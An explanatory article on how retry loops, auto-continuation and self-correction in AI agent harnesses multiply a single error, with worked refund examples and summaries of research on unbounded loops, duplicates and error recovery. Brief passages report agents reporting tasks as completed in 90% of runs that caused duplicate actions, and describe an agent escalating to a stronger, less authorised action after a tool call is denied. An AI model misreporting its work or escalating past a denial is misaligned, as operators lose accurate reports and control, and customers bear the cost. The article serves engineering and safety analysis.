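# How retry loops and auto-continuation turn one AI agent error into repeated or escalating harm

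## What an agent loop is and how it can multiply an error

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly during a task. On its own, the model only produces text. The program, called the harness (many engineers say "scaffold"), checks that text for requests to act, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a payment. It carries out the action, returns the result to the model, and either calls the model again or stops. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who read the source code of eleven coding agents, describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

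Repeated calls let an agent recover from a failed command, but they also let it repeat a wrong action several times. The two features of the harness that matter most here are retry loops, which resend a failed action, and auto-continuation, which restarts an agent after it has stopped. Either of these ordinary features can turn a small mistake into a large one.

### How the loop runs

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, gives a small example. A developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model requests the test command, and the harness runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model requests two files and receives their contents. It then requests an edit and a second test run, and all the tests pass. Finally, the model sends a short message that requests no action, and the harness ends the loop.

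A step is one model output, the action it causes, and the result that comes back. A trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in a run. Vendors tend to use the term "turn" instead, but define it differently. Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as one turn. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent by one of its engineers, counts everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply as one turn, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of 20 turns could therefore allow 20 rounds of action or several thousand.

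The text that the model receives at a step is its context. Bolin writes that in Codex, every request includes the instructions, the user's message, and every earlier tool call and result. Suppose the instructions and the task take up 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each step adds 1,000. Ten steps then send 65,000 tokens in total, and twenty steps send 230,000, about three and a half times as many. Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows quadratically, but adds that with caching of the unchanged beginning of the prompt, the computation needed to run the model grows only linearly. When the context nears its maximum size, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

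The same accumulation explains how an error stays alive. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the agent's memory at step *t* as

M(t) = μ( M(t−1), O(t), Z(t−1), E(t−1) )

where O is the new observation, Z the model's previous reasoning, E the feedback from its previous action, and μ whatever rule combines them. The model's own earlier reasoning is thus an input to its next decision, and nothing in the formula separates a true belief from a false one. If step 3 put a wrong figure into the context, step 4 starts from that figure.

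A complete loop fits in eight lines of code. The one below is a simplified version of the loop that Barbaste and colleagues reproduce from Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of roughly 100 lines. The comments mark where four common additions would go.

```
1  context = [instructions, task]       # planner-executor split: another model call wrote this task
2  for step in 1 .. max_steps:          # the bound
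3      output = model(context)
4      if output requests no action:
5          return output                # run-until-done mode: test here; if the test fails, go on
6      result = execute(output.action)  # automatic retry: repeat this line before the model is called
7      context += [output, result]      # self-correction loop: a checker adds its criticism here
8  report "stopped at the bound"
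```

Lines 6 and 7 and the return to line 3 form a feedback path, in which the result of one step leads to another call. The loop has two exits. It ends at line 5 only if the model produces an output without an action. Line 2 sets a bound, a limit that stops the loop whatever the model outputs. Real projects sometimes lack this bound. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 68 such cases across 47 projects.

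### Four additions to the basic loop

An automatic retry repeats an action that has returned an error or no answer, so an action with two retries has up to three attempts. The retry is usually in ordinary networking code beneath line 6, so the model receives only the final result and has no record of how many attempts came before it.

In a self-correction loop, the model or a separate checker reviews earlier output and the model tries again. Aider, one of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, applies the model's edits, runs a code checker and the tests, and sends any problems they find back to the model, at most three times by default. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls this pattern evaluator-optimizer, in which one model call writes and another criticises. A review can stop a bad action only if it happens before line 6. After that, it can only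 prompt an attempt to undo the action.

In a planner-executor split, one model call writes the plan and others carry it out. The executors are often sub-agents, each running its own copy of the eight lines, so a single "action" on line 6 may contain a whole second loop. In Anthropic's toolkit, a sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation, without the parent's earlier steps, and returns only its final answer. This saves context, but a sub-agent with a wrong number in its instructions may have nothing to check it against.

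In a run-until-done mode, the model that does the work doesn't decide when to stop. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents such a mode in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user states a condition, for instance that all tests in a folder pass. Each time the agent stops, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the harness restarts the agent with the second model's reason as guidance. The second model cannot run commands or open files, so it is better at judging test results, which appear in full in the conversation, than actions whose outcomes were never recorded there.

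Harnesses combine these freely. A single agent may have retries inside its tools, a checker on its edits, and a completion test around the whole run.

### A refund sent three times

Anthropic lists refunds among the actions that support agents take. In an invented example, a customer-service agent must refund $40, but the model enters $400. The payment goes through, but the reply gets lost and the tool reports a timeout. The harness retries after timeouts, so it sends the request again. The second and third attempts also go through and end in timeouts, and then the harness reaches its limit of three attempts. The customer has received $1,200.

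Two things went wrong, and they have different owners. The model chose the wrong amount. The harness then sent that amount three times. The amplification factor separates the two by comparing the harm with the loop active to the harm of the same error with the loop's repetition switched off:

amplification factor = harm with repetition ÷ harm without repetition

Without retries, the harness would have paid $400 once, and the loss would have been 400 − 40 = $360. With retries, the loss is 3 × 400 − 40 = $1,160. The factor is 1,160 ÷ 360, or about 3.2. A factor of 1 would mean that the loop made no difference, and a factor below 1 would mean that it reduced the loss. If a checker had compared the amount with the order before payment and sent the model back to correct it, the loss and the factor would both be zero.

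The ratio depends heavily on the size of the original mistake. If the model had entered $50, the loss would have been $10 without retries and $110 with them, a factor of 11 for a much smaller sum of money. If it had entered the correct $40, the loss would have been nothing without retries and $80 with them. The ratio is then undefined, because the loop caused the entire harm. It is safer to quote both losses next to the ratio.

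The multiplication also depends on whether the tool's action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no effect beyond that of doing it once. Setting an account to "closed" is idempotent, while paying out money usually isn't. But some payment services tie a refund to a particular charge and ignore repeats. Refunds work this way in the test environment of six simulated services that Li (2026) built for *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* On such a service, the three attempts would cost $360, the same as one, and the factor would be 1.

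The $360 figure applies if "switched off" means that the agent halts after the first timeout and a person takes over. If the harness instead passes the timeout to the model, the model may decide to send the refund again, and the extra money is paid out through a different feedback loop. So a factor always applies to one named loop, with the rest of the system held fixed.

Other papers use "amplification" more broadly. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, uses "error amplification" for small deviations that accumulate over many steps until the outcome is qualitatively different. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses "cascade amplification" for the spread of one planted error through a group of agents, measured as the share of agents that have adopted the error after each message. Both uses describe growth during a run, but neither shows how much of the damage the loop causes, which requires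 a comparison with the loop turned off.

### Four ways the harm grows

Repeating a payment is only one way for a loop to make matters worse. There are four:

- The same act happens again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, point out that trying again helps when the reasoning was at fault, but that after a payment whose reply got lost, "retry is not a correction; it is a duplication".
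- The cost grows with the context. Each further step sends the whole history again, so the twentieth failed attempt sends more data than the second.
- The act escalates, meaning that a later attempt uses a stronger or less authorised action than the one that failed. When a harness built on Anthropic's toolkit denies a tool call, the model receives the refusal as an ordinary result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed; the danger lies in what the other approach is.
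- The error spreads to other agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a wrong output that would stay isolated in a single agent can start a silent chain among several, often with broader consequences at each step.

The refund error could develop in any of these ways. If the refund tool keeps timing out, the model might escalate by switching to a manual bank transfer. It might also spread the error by writing "refund of $400 pending" into a record that an accounting agent reads the next morning.

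### The same retry can repair or amplify

Developers build loops because they often work. In Anthropic's worked case, the failing tests would have stayed broken if the harness had called the model only once. Deciding whether to retry is harder for actions in the outside world. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) notes that retrying after a timeout risks a duplicate, while not retrying can leave the task incomplete. A timeout shows only that no answer arrived in time. The request may have failed, may have succeeded, or may still be on its way.

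Li's experiments measured how often agents caused duplicates in 25,930 runs with nine recent models, on tasks such as billing customers, sending notices and deploying software, with faults injected at chosen points. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When the failed request had never executed, retrying was the right choice, and the agents completed the task in 99% of runs and caused a duplicate in 0.6%. When the request had executed and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost never duplicated it (0.5%), because they checked the current state before acting. When the request was still in transit, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because they checked before the original arrived, found nothing and sent the request again.

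At the timeout, the agent can't tell these three situations apart. The same careful retry fixes the failure in one and performs the action twice in another, so the number of retries alone doesn't determine whether a loop is safe.

Automatic retries take away the model's chance to check whether an action has already happened before the request is sent again. In a comparison using four of the models, Li added a layer that silently resent failed requests up to three times, as common client software does. The share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever a reply was lost, the layer had already repeated the action by the time the model received any result. These runs had no planted mistake like the $400, so they correspond to the version of the refund with the correct amount, where the retries cause all the harm.

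An operator also can't rely on the agent to report duplicates. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them.

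## Listing the loops and calculating the worst case

The harness's code and settings determine which actions can repeat and what would stop them, so they are enough for a first estimate of how much harm a loop can do, even before the agent has run.

### Making the list

The list should start with the actions that cost money or change something outside the agent, and include every way the program can repeat each one. Some of these are loops in the source code. Many have no visible loop, such as a retry setting in a networking library, an exception handler that calls the same function again, a workflow that returns to an earlier stage, or an agent that another agent can call as a tool. Others come from software around the agent. For example, the plug-in in Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs parts of an agent under Temporal's automatic retries, which a developer reading only the agent's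 logic would miss.

Then record what decides whether each path continues, what it can repeat, and which bound covers it. The deciding factor may be fixed code such as a counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an exception. Here is the list for a larger version of the invented refund agent, with retries at three levels and a checker that reviews the outcome:

| Feedback path | What decides whether it continues | What it can repeat | Bound |
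|---|---|---|---|
| Networking client resends a request after a timeout | Exception, then a counter | One payment | 3 attempts |
| Refund tool calls the client again after an error | Exception, then a counter | All the client's attempts | 3 attempts |
| Harness repeats a failed tool call | Tool result, then a counter | Everything the tool did | 3 attempts |
| Model requests another action | Model output | Any tool call | 20 steps |
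| Checker rejects the outcome and the harness restarts the agent | Second model's output | The whole run | None |

The last column lists each path's bound, which is whatever still stops the path when everything except the fixed code behaves as badly as possible. In that case, the model always asks for another action, every tool reports a failure, and the checker never approves. Nothing then stops the checker's path, so this agent has no finite worst case until somebody adds a limit there.

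### Exits and limits that leave a loop open

Most agent loops end when the model stops issuing actions, which works in ordinary runs. But its decision to stop is least reliable when the model is confused or a tool returns something misleading, so an operator needs a bound for those runs.

Hou and colleagues give an example from Bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions keeps calling a model for as long as the finish reason in the model's response is a tool call. If the tool is web search, the function adds the request to the message history and calls the model again. A "break" statement exits only the inner loop over the tool requests, so the outer loop continues. The number of model calls therefore depends on the model's responses, and indirectly on anyone who can influence what the model reads. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the code or its settings and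 needs only ordinary inputs such as a document, a support ticket or a web address.

A real limit can also be on the wrong loop. The refund agent has a limit of 20 steps per run, but each time the checker rejects the outcome, the harness starts a new run and resets the count to zero. Ten rejections therefore allow eleven runs, or up to 220 steps. A limit on an inner loop also limits the outer loop only if every pass of the outer loop adds to a count that doesn't reset.

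Developers sometimes add the outer loop to deal with the turn limit. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer whose agent kept reaching its turn limit caught the exception and tried one more round of tool calls, which ended in the same exception. One extra round does little damage, but the same handler inside a loop that repeats until it succeeds would cancel the limit.

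### How IAL-Scan checks code for missing bounds

Hou and colleagues automated this kind of review. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions "without an effective stopping bound". A state-growing action adds to the text or data that the next pass reads. The loop is called infinite because nothing in the code guarantees that it will end, although an actual run may still stop.

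Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's Python code without running it, and works in four stages.

1. It translates the code into a common vocabulary of loops, model and tool calls, state updates, exits and limits. This is necessary because the eight frameworks it supports express the same behaviour in different ways. A handoff in OpenAI's toolkit and a delegation in CrewAI, for instance, both transfer work to another agent.
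2. It builds a graph, which the team calls the Agentic Loop Dependence Graph. The nodes are the loops, costly calls, growing state and the scopes that contain them. The edges are the ways in which execution can pass from one to another, including those that a framework creates behind the scenes. In the Bisheng example, the loop, the model call and the message history are all nodes, and an edge leads from the end of the loop back to its start.
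3. It searches the graph for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other (strongly connected components), since any repetition must lie inside such a group. It keeps a group only if an agent can enter it and if it contains costly calls or growing state. It drops harmless cycles such as code that pages through search results.
4. It checks bound coverage. For each remaining group, it identifies what controls continuation, then looks for a limit that applies to that controller or to a scope enclosing the whole path. Bisheng's exit stays in the graph, but IAL-Scan doesn't count it as a bound, because it depends on the model's output.

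A language model, GPT-5.5, then reads the surviving candidates and may only remove some of them. Two of the researchers reviewed what was left.

The code analysis of 6,549 repositories produced 340 candidate failures in 264 projects. The language model cut these to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68 in 47 projects. Of the 68, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were unlimited rounds of tool calls, and 14 were conversations among several agents without a turn limit. The rest were workflow loops (9), messages that re-entered the same process (7), and loops through delegation, evaluators or repeated agent runs (5). In 26 of the 68 failures, stopping the loop depended on the model's output.

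The LangGraph and AutoGen frameworks account for 45 of the failures. Both let developers create loops through framework calls, with no loop statement in the source, so a text search for "while" would miss many of these loops. Human reviewers can also learn from the six false alarms. Each of those loops had a bound that was hard to see, such as a fallback counter outside the loop body or a framework default that the project never mentioned.

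The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the corpus, but that isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. The team looked for missed cases only in the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, by examining extra alerts from two other methods, and found seven more failures. Nobody looked for missed cases in the other 6,285 repositories. The tool also doesn't cover other programming languages and frameworks, or loops whose lack of progress shows up only in the meaning of the text. For example, it wouldn't flag an agent that rewrites the same paragraph 500 times under a limit of 1,000 steps. The method is entirely static analysis, so the researchers inferred the listed impacts from the code, including exhausted budgets in 65 of the 68 cases.

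Hou and colleagues also tested whether a coding agent could do the review, giving OpenAI's Codex three minutes per project. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures, raised 140 alerts in total, and ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264 projects. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because its own findings were the answer key. In three identical runs, IAL-Scan's code analysis gave the same 340 candidates each time, but the number of confirmed failures left after the language model's filtering varied from 68 to 64 to 60.

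### Two of the confirmed failures

The planner in the LiteRAG project asks a model to write a plan. The request sits inside two nested loops, each of which runs until a success flag is true. If the program can't parse the plan, an exception handler discards the error and the flag stays false. If the plan parses but the program rejects it, the code sets the flag back to false. Either way, the program repeats the same model call, with no retry limit, timeout or token budget. In the table's terms, an exception controls the first path, the program's check of the model's output controls the second, and the last column is empty for both.

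The other case is in NVIDIA's template for a virtual assistant. A function calls the model in a loop that ends only when the model produces text or a tool request. If the output is empty, the function appends the user message "Respond with a real output." and tries again. This is a sensible fix for an occasional blank reply, but if a conversation reliably produces blank replies, the function keeps resending the entire history, with one more copy of the reminder each time.

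### What the default limits count

Many projects rely on their frameworks' built-in limits, but these can be misleading because each framework counts something different.

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of functions, called nodes, that run in rounds called super-steps. According to LangChain, the company that develops it, a run stops with an error after 25 super-steps unless the developer sets another limit. In the forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed within a limit of 50. The answer was that each model call takes one super-step, and all the tools the model requests at the same time share another. A simple agent that makes N model calls therefore uses 2N super-steps. The default of 25 allows 12 model calls but sets no limit on tool calls, so requesting five refunds at once uses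 no more super-steps than requesting one.

A node is also an ordinary function, as LangChain's older Python guide explains, and what happens inside it doesn't count toward the limit of 25 super-steps. NVIDIA's function has the form of a LangGraph node because it receives the conversation state and returns an update. If it runs as one, its endless loop would take place within a single super-step, and the limit would never stop it.

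OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop in which the program calls the model, carries out any tool requests, and repeats until the model gives a final answer or the number of passes exceeds a setting called max_turns. The reference for version 0.6.0, which Tessl reproduces, lists a default of 10. Here too, one pass can contain several tool calls. AutoGen and CrewAI also have caps, but AutoGen lets developers end a conversation with a test on the latest message as well. That test is another exit that depends on model output, which may help explain why 22 of the 68 failures involved AutoGen.

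Some defaults are so high that they hardly limit anything. Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made harness for long tasks, raises the limit to 10,000 super-steps, according to *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*, a forum thread about its JavaScript version. By the same arithmetic, that allows up to 5,000 model calls. A path with this limit is still bounded, so IAL-Scan presumably wouldn't report it. LangChain's coding agent also has a cost threshold, $50 by default, but according to LangChain, crossing it produces a warning and the agent continues.

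The limit in force may also differ from the one in the code. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reports that a limit of 100 worked locally, but the deployed agent still stopped at 25. Lowering a limit can also fail, because one setting in LangChain's Python reference has a minimum of 25 and the software replaces anything lower with another value. It is safer to measure the limit in the deployed system by running a test agent that always requests one more harmless action and noting where it stops.

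### Multiplying the attempts

When retries are nested, each attempt by an outer layer can use up all the attempts of the layer inside it. With *a* attempts at each of *L* layers, the innermost action can therefore run up to

a × a × … × a = a^L

times. If the layers differ, multiply their separate limits. The refund agent has three layers with three attempts each, which allows 27 payments. If all of them go through and only the replies get lost, the customer receives 27 × $400 = $10,800 instead of $40, a loss of $10,760. Without any retries the loss would have been $360, so the amplification factor is about 30. Nobody chose the number 27; three developers each chose 3.

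Engineers who run large online services have long known that retries can bring a system down. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running such services, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the clients send those again a second later, on top of the normal traffic. The server now has 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300 a second later. As the rejections keep growing, the server may crash and shift its load to other servers. Even if traffic falls to 9,000 requests per second, retries may keep the server overloaded.

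The same chapter warns against retrying at several levels. If three layers above an overloaded database each retry three times, one user click can cause 64 attempts on the database, because three retries mean four attempts per layer and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. It is easy to confuse retries with attempts when reading a settings file, and for the refund agent that mistake would raise the loss from $10,760 to $25,560.

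In Google's example, the extra requests mostly fail, and the harm is the load they create. But in the refund example, every extra attempt issues another refund, because the payments succeed and only the confirmations fail.

Nested retries are also hard to notice in normal operation. Suppose each attempt fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The innermost layer makes 1.11 attempts on average, and all three of its attempts fail only once in a thousand cases, so the outer layers rarely retry. The whole stack therefore still averages about 1.11 attempts, but this rises to 27 during an outage in which every attempt fails. A test with occasional random errors would not reveal this, so a tester has to make the payment service fail continuously or, better, accept every payment and never reply.

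The model's own loop multiplies the total again if the model responds to each reported failure by requesting the refund once more. Each request can lead to 27 payments, so one request at each of its 20 steps could lead to 540 payments and a loss of $215,960. The checker's restarts would multiply this further, and nobody has set a limit on them.

### The cost of a growing context

The growing context has a worst case of its own, even when the repeated action is harmless. Let *P* be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the context (instructions, tool descriptions and the task) and *g* the number that each iteration adds. The first iteration reads P tokens, the second P + g, the third P + 2g, and iteration *k* reads P + (k − 1)g. The growth terms add up to g(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)), so *n* iterations read

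total input = nP + g · n(n − 1)/2

With P = 10,000 and g = 2,000, ten iterations read 100,000 + 90,000 = 190,000 tokens. A hundred iterations read 1,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.9 million, about 57 times as many. The two parts of the formula are equal at n = 1 + 2P/g, or 11 here. In shorter runs the fixed part is larger, so shortening the instructions saves the most tokens. Stopping earlier saves the most in longer runs, where the history is larger.

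The formula can also be used to check published estimates. Pan estimates in *Retry Budgets for LLM Agents* that when 20% of steps fail and each retry resends the history, a three-step agent uses 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens as it would without failures, and a five-step agent 2.2 to 2.5 times. If every failed attempt adds as much text as a successful one, the formula gives 1.9 for three steps and 1.7 for five, but only when the agent has almost no fixed context. With the values of P and g above, it gives about 1.4 for both. Retries do use more tokens than a simple count of calls suggests, but resending the history doesn't by itself explain why Pan's estimates rise so steeply with the number of steps.

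Prompt caching makes a loop less expensive but doesn't change how often the agent acts. The provider charges less for the part of the context that it has already processed. Of the 10.9 million tokens in the hundred-iteration run, only 208,000 are new, and the other 10.7 million are repeated. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price (an assumed rate, which ignores any charge for storing the text), the run costs as much as 1.28 million ordinary tokens. This total is lower but still grows with the square of *n*. Caches also expire, so a loop that waits a long time between attempts may be charged the full price each time.

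Summarising the history slows the growth in total tokens read. According to the forum thread on Deep Agents, a summary is triggered at 170,000 tokens, which the example above would reach at iteration 81. If each summary brings the context back down to 20,000 tokens, the average call reads about 95,000, and from then on the total grows in proportion to *n*. At 5,000 model calls, the run would read around 475 million tokens. That's a large saving in a long run, but summarising also removes an accidental safeguard. A runaway loop would otherwise exceed the maximum context size and fail with an error, whereas summarising lets it continue until it reaches some other limit. LangChain's Python reference for *create_deep_agent* lists summarisation among the components that are on by default.

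### Duplicates after a timeout

Multiplying the attempts gives the number of requests, but not how many take effect, because work can continue after the caller has stopped waiting. Google gives an example with three servers. Server A sends B a request with a 10-second deadline. B is busy for 8 seconds, then passes the job to C with a new 20-second deadline, when it should have passed on the remaining 2 seconds. C starts work 5 seconds later. A stopped waiting 3 seconds before that, but C's deadline is still 15 seconds away, so C does the job.

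For Google this is wasted effort, since nobody is waiting for the answer. But if C's job is to pay a refund, the customer receives money for a request that A has recorded as failed, and receives it twice if A tries again. An agent that checks the account after 11 seconds finds no refund, because C won't start for another 2 seconds. The strongest models in Li's experiments caused duplicates in this gap between the caller giving up and the work finishing. A shorter timeout widens the gap, since the caller gives up sooner while the work takes just as long.

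Whether a duplicate matters depends on whether the action is idempotent. Some common cases:

| Action | Effect of doing it again |
|---|---|
| Read an order | None, apart from the cost |
| Set a delivery address | None, if nobody has changed it in the meantime |
| Delete a file by name | None, but the repeat may return an error |
| Add $40 to a balance | Another $40 |
| Open a support ticket | A second ticket, unless the service detects duplicates |
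| Send an e-mail | A second e-mail |
| Run a script | Depends on every command in it |

Actions that set a value are usually idempotent, and actions that add something usually aren't, but the qualifications in the table matter for agents. Idempotence doesn't protect against delay. If a request to set a delivery address gets stuck in a queue and the customer corrects the address by hand, the delayed request can then restore the old one. Repeating a deletion is harmless in itself, but the model receives the message "file not found" and may look for the file elsewhere.

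Repeats by the model are also harder to catch than repeats by a networking library. The library sends the same bytes each time, so a service can detect the duplicate, especially if the request carries a unique key. A model writes each attempt from scratch, so it may reword the e-mail or split a $400 refund into two payments of $200, and a service that compares requests will treat these as new.

If an action is idempotent on the service in question, its harm counts once in the worst case, however many attempts the layers allow, and only token use grows. For every other action, the harm is multiplied by the full product of the layers' attempt limits. An operator who doesn't know whether an action is idempotent should use the full product until they have tested it by sending the same request twice to the real service.

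## Judging whether a self-correction loop repairs or repeats an error

The worst-case figures so far apply when every attempt repeats the mistake, but agents often notice and correct their errors. To judge a self-correction loop, an operator has to estimate how likely the next attempt is to fix the error and weigh that against the harm the attempt could do.

### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 trajectories of agents doing ordinary computer work and marked 1,403 errors in them. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked them. An error counted as recovered if the trajectory later showed that the obstacle had gone away without outside help. In one example, an agent searching for a flight clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises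 the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8 to continue the search.

The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, slightly more than half. The rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks, such as editing documents and spreadsheets, and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48. These medians exclude errors that the agents never recovered from, so a typical error may last longer than two or three steps. The agents usually recognised an error within about one step, but correcting it took longer and varied more.

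All four models are old by now, and the newest, Kimi K2.5, dates from January 2026. The desktop trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (65.9%) and Kimi K2.5 (60.9%). The web trajectories came from the August 2025 version of GPT-5. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 was still 20.6 percentage points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may well recover more often than any of these did. The gap between desktop and web is harder to interpret because the model and the harness changed along with the type of task.

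In the 727 trajectories that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of cases when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovering from some errors was no better than recovering from none, probably in part because a partial recovery requires at least two errors, so that group contains the more troubled runs. A single unresolved error can also make a task fail. A tester should therefore count the errors that remain at the end of a run, since the number that the agent fixed is a poor guide to the outcome.

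Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After one recovery, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. But some types of error may be easy to fix every time, and the comparison doesn't include same-type errors that followed a failed recovery. In each same-type case, the agent also repeated a kind of mistake it had already fixed.

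An agent can recover in this sense without undoing the harm. One that e-mails the wrong customer and then the right one could count as recovered, because nothing blocks the task any more.

### Why a retry may not be a fresh attempt

A model's failed attempt usually influences its next one, because the failed attempt is still in the context and the model was trained to produce likely continuations of whatever the context contains.

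Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this influence in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately easy task. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

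To test whether the decline came from the length of the context alone or also from the errors in it, the team replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning, and making the model larger didn't help.

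The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why. Deleting the history also helped the models that don't reason first.

Reasoning turned out to be a weaker protection on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model either started from nothing or first saw one or two failed solutions, with an instruction to check them before writing its own. The table has the accuracy of five of the models on 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 answers per problem:

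| Model | No failed solution | One failed solution | Two failed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost little accuracy here, and on the previous year's problems one failed solution barely affected them. The smallest model in the table lost more than half its accuracy. So the result matters most for operators who run small models to save money, although nobody has repeated the test with the newest large models.

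Telling models that the solution was wrong and warning them not to copy the answer didn't restore their accuracy. When models worked out for themselves that the solution was wrong, the Nemotron models returned to roughly their normal accuracy or above it, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its own.

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to find out what the models were taking from failed solutions. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another, with fewer edits meaning greater similarity. Solutions written after a failed one resembled it more than solutions written from scratch did, so the models were reusing part of its structure.

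A tester can apply the same idea to an agent's log by comparing successive attempts. If they differ only in wording or in one parameter, the loop is mostly repeating itself. The tester can also compare the loop with separate attempts that can't see each other. If the loop does no better, it isn't benefiting from the feedback. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its own answer, but rose when it answered the same problems several times independently and the majority answer was chosen.

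### When the model treats the error as its own

The failed solutions in that experiment came from a few reference models, so most of the models were reading another model's mistakes. An agent in a loop usually reads its own mistakes, and the harness labels them as its own by giving each part of the context a role, such as user message, tool result or the model's own thoughts. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this label matters.

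1. They inserted a wrong claim into the model's own reasoning, for instance that 5 × 16 = 96.
2. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the tasks in which it didn't correct the claim.
3. They asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the control condition they added nothing else. In the others, an exact copy of the claim came just before the request, labelled as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory.
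4. Another model judged whether the response explicitly named the claim as wrong.

Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the arithmetic errors in the control condition. It flagged 60.0% when the copy was labelled as a user message and 86.7% when it was labelled as memory, but only 3.3% when it was labelled as a tool result. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3% with the memory label. At least one label produced a statistically significant increase in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task type tested.

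The team tested whether the copy helped only by pointing the model to the right place. When they repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B flagged it in 23.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% when the copy had the memory label. Setting the copy apart with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate to between 33% and 40%. So part of the gain comes from separating the claim from the surrounding text, and the rest from the label.

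The final answers changed much less. With the memory label, Qwen's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 80.0% and Llama's fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. With only 30 tasks per condition, neither change was statistically significant. The models had often redone the sum correctly without mentioning the wrong claim. Relabelling therefore exposes errors more than it repairs them. Exposing them is still somewhat useful in an agent, because an unflagged wrong figure stays in the history, where a later step or another agent may use it.

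These were mostly older models that don't reason before answering. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in every condition, though in a small test, and gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% without any relabelling. For models with the problem, it seems sensible to have a separate call review the earlier output, presented as a document to examine. A general warning is no substitute. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it flagged only 3.3% of errors. The wording around the document also matters. Models adopted a wrong claim labelled as memory in 3.3% of cases, but in 70% when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

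### Removing the error from the context

Deleting errors from the context so that they don't cause more errors worked for Sinha and colleagues, whose running total existed only in the text. But when an agent has written a wrong value to a database, deleting the mistake from the context does not correct the value.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In their first experiment, an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right entry for each slot. The team stopped 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong entry, edited the history, and had one of the two models continue. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished entries ended up correct:

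| History that the model received | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Error rewritten as a correct, completed action | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and the correct value | 66% |

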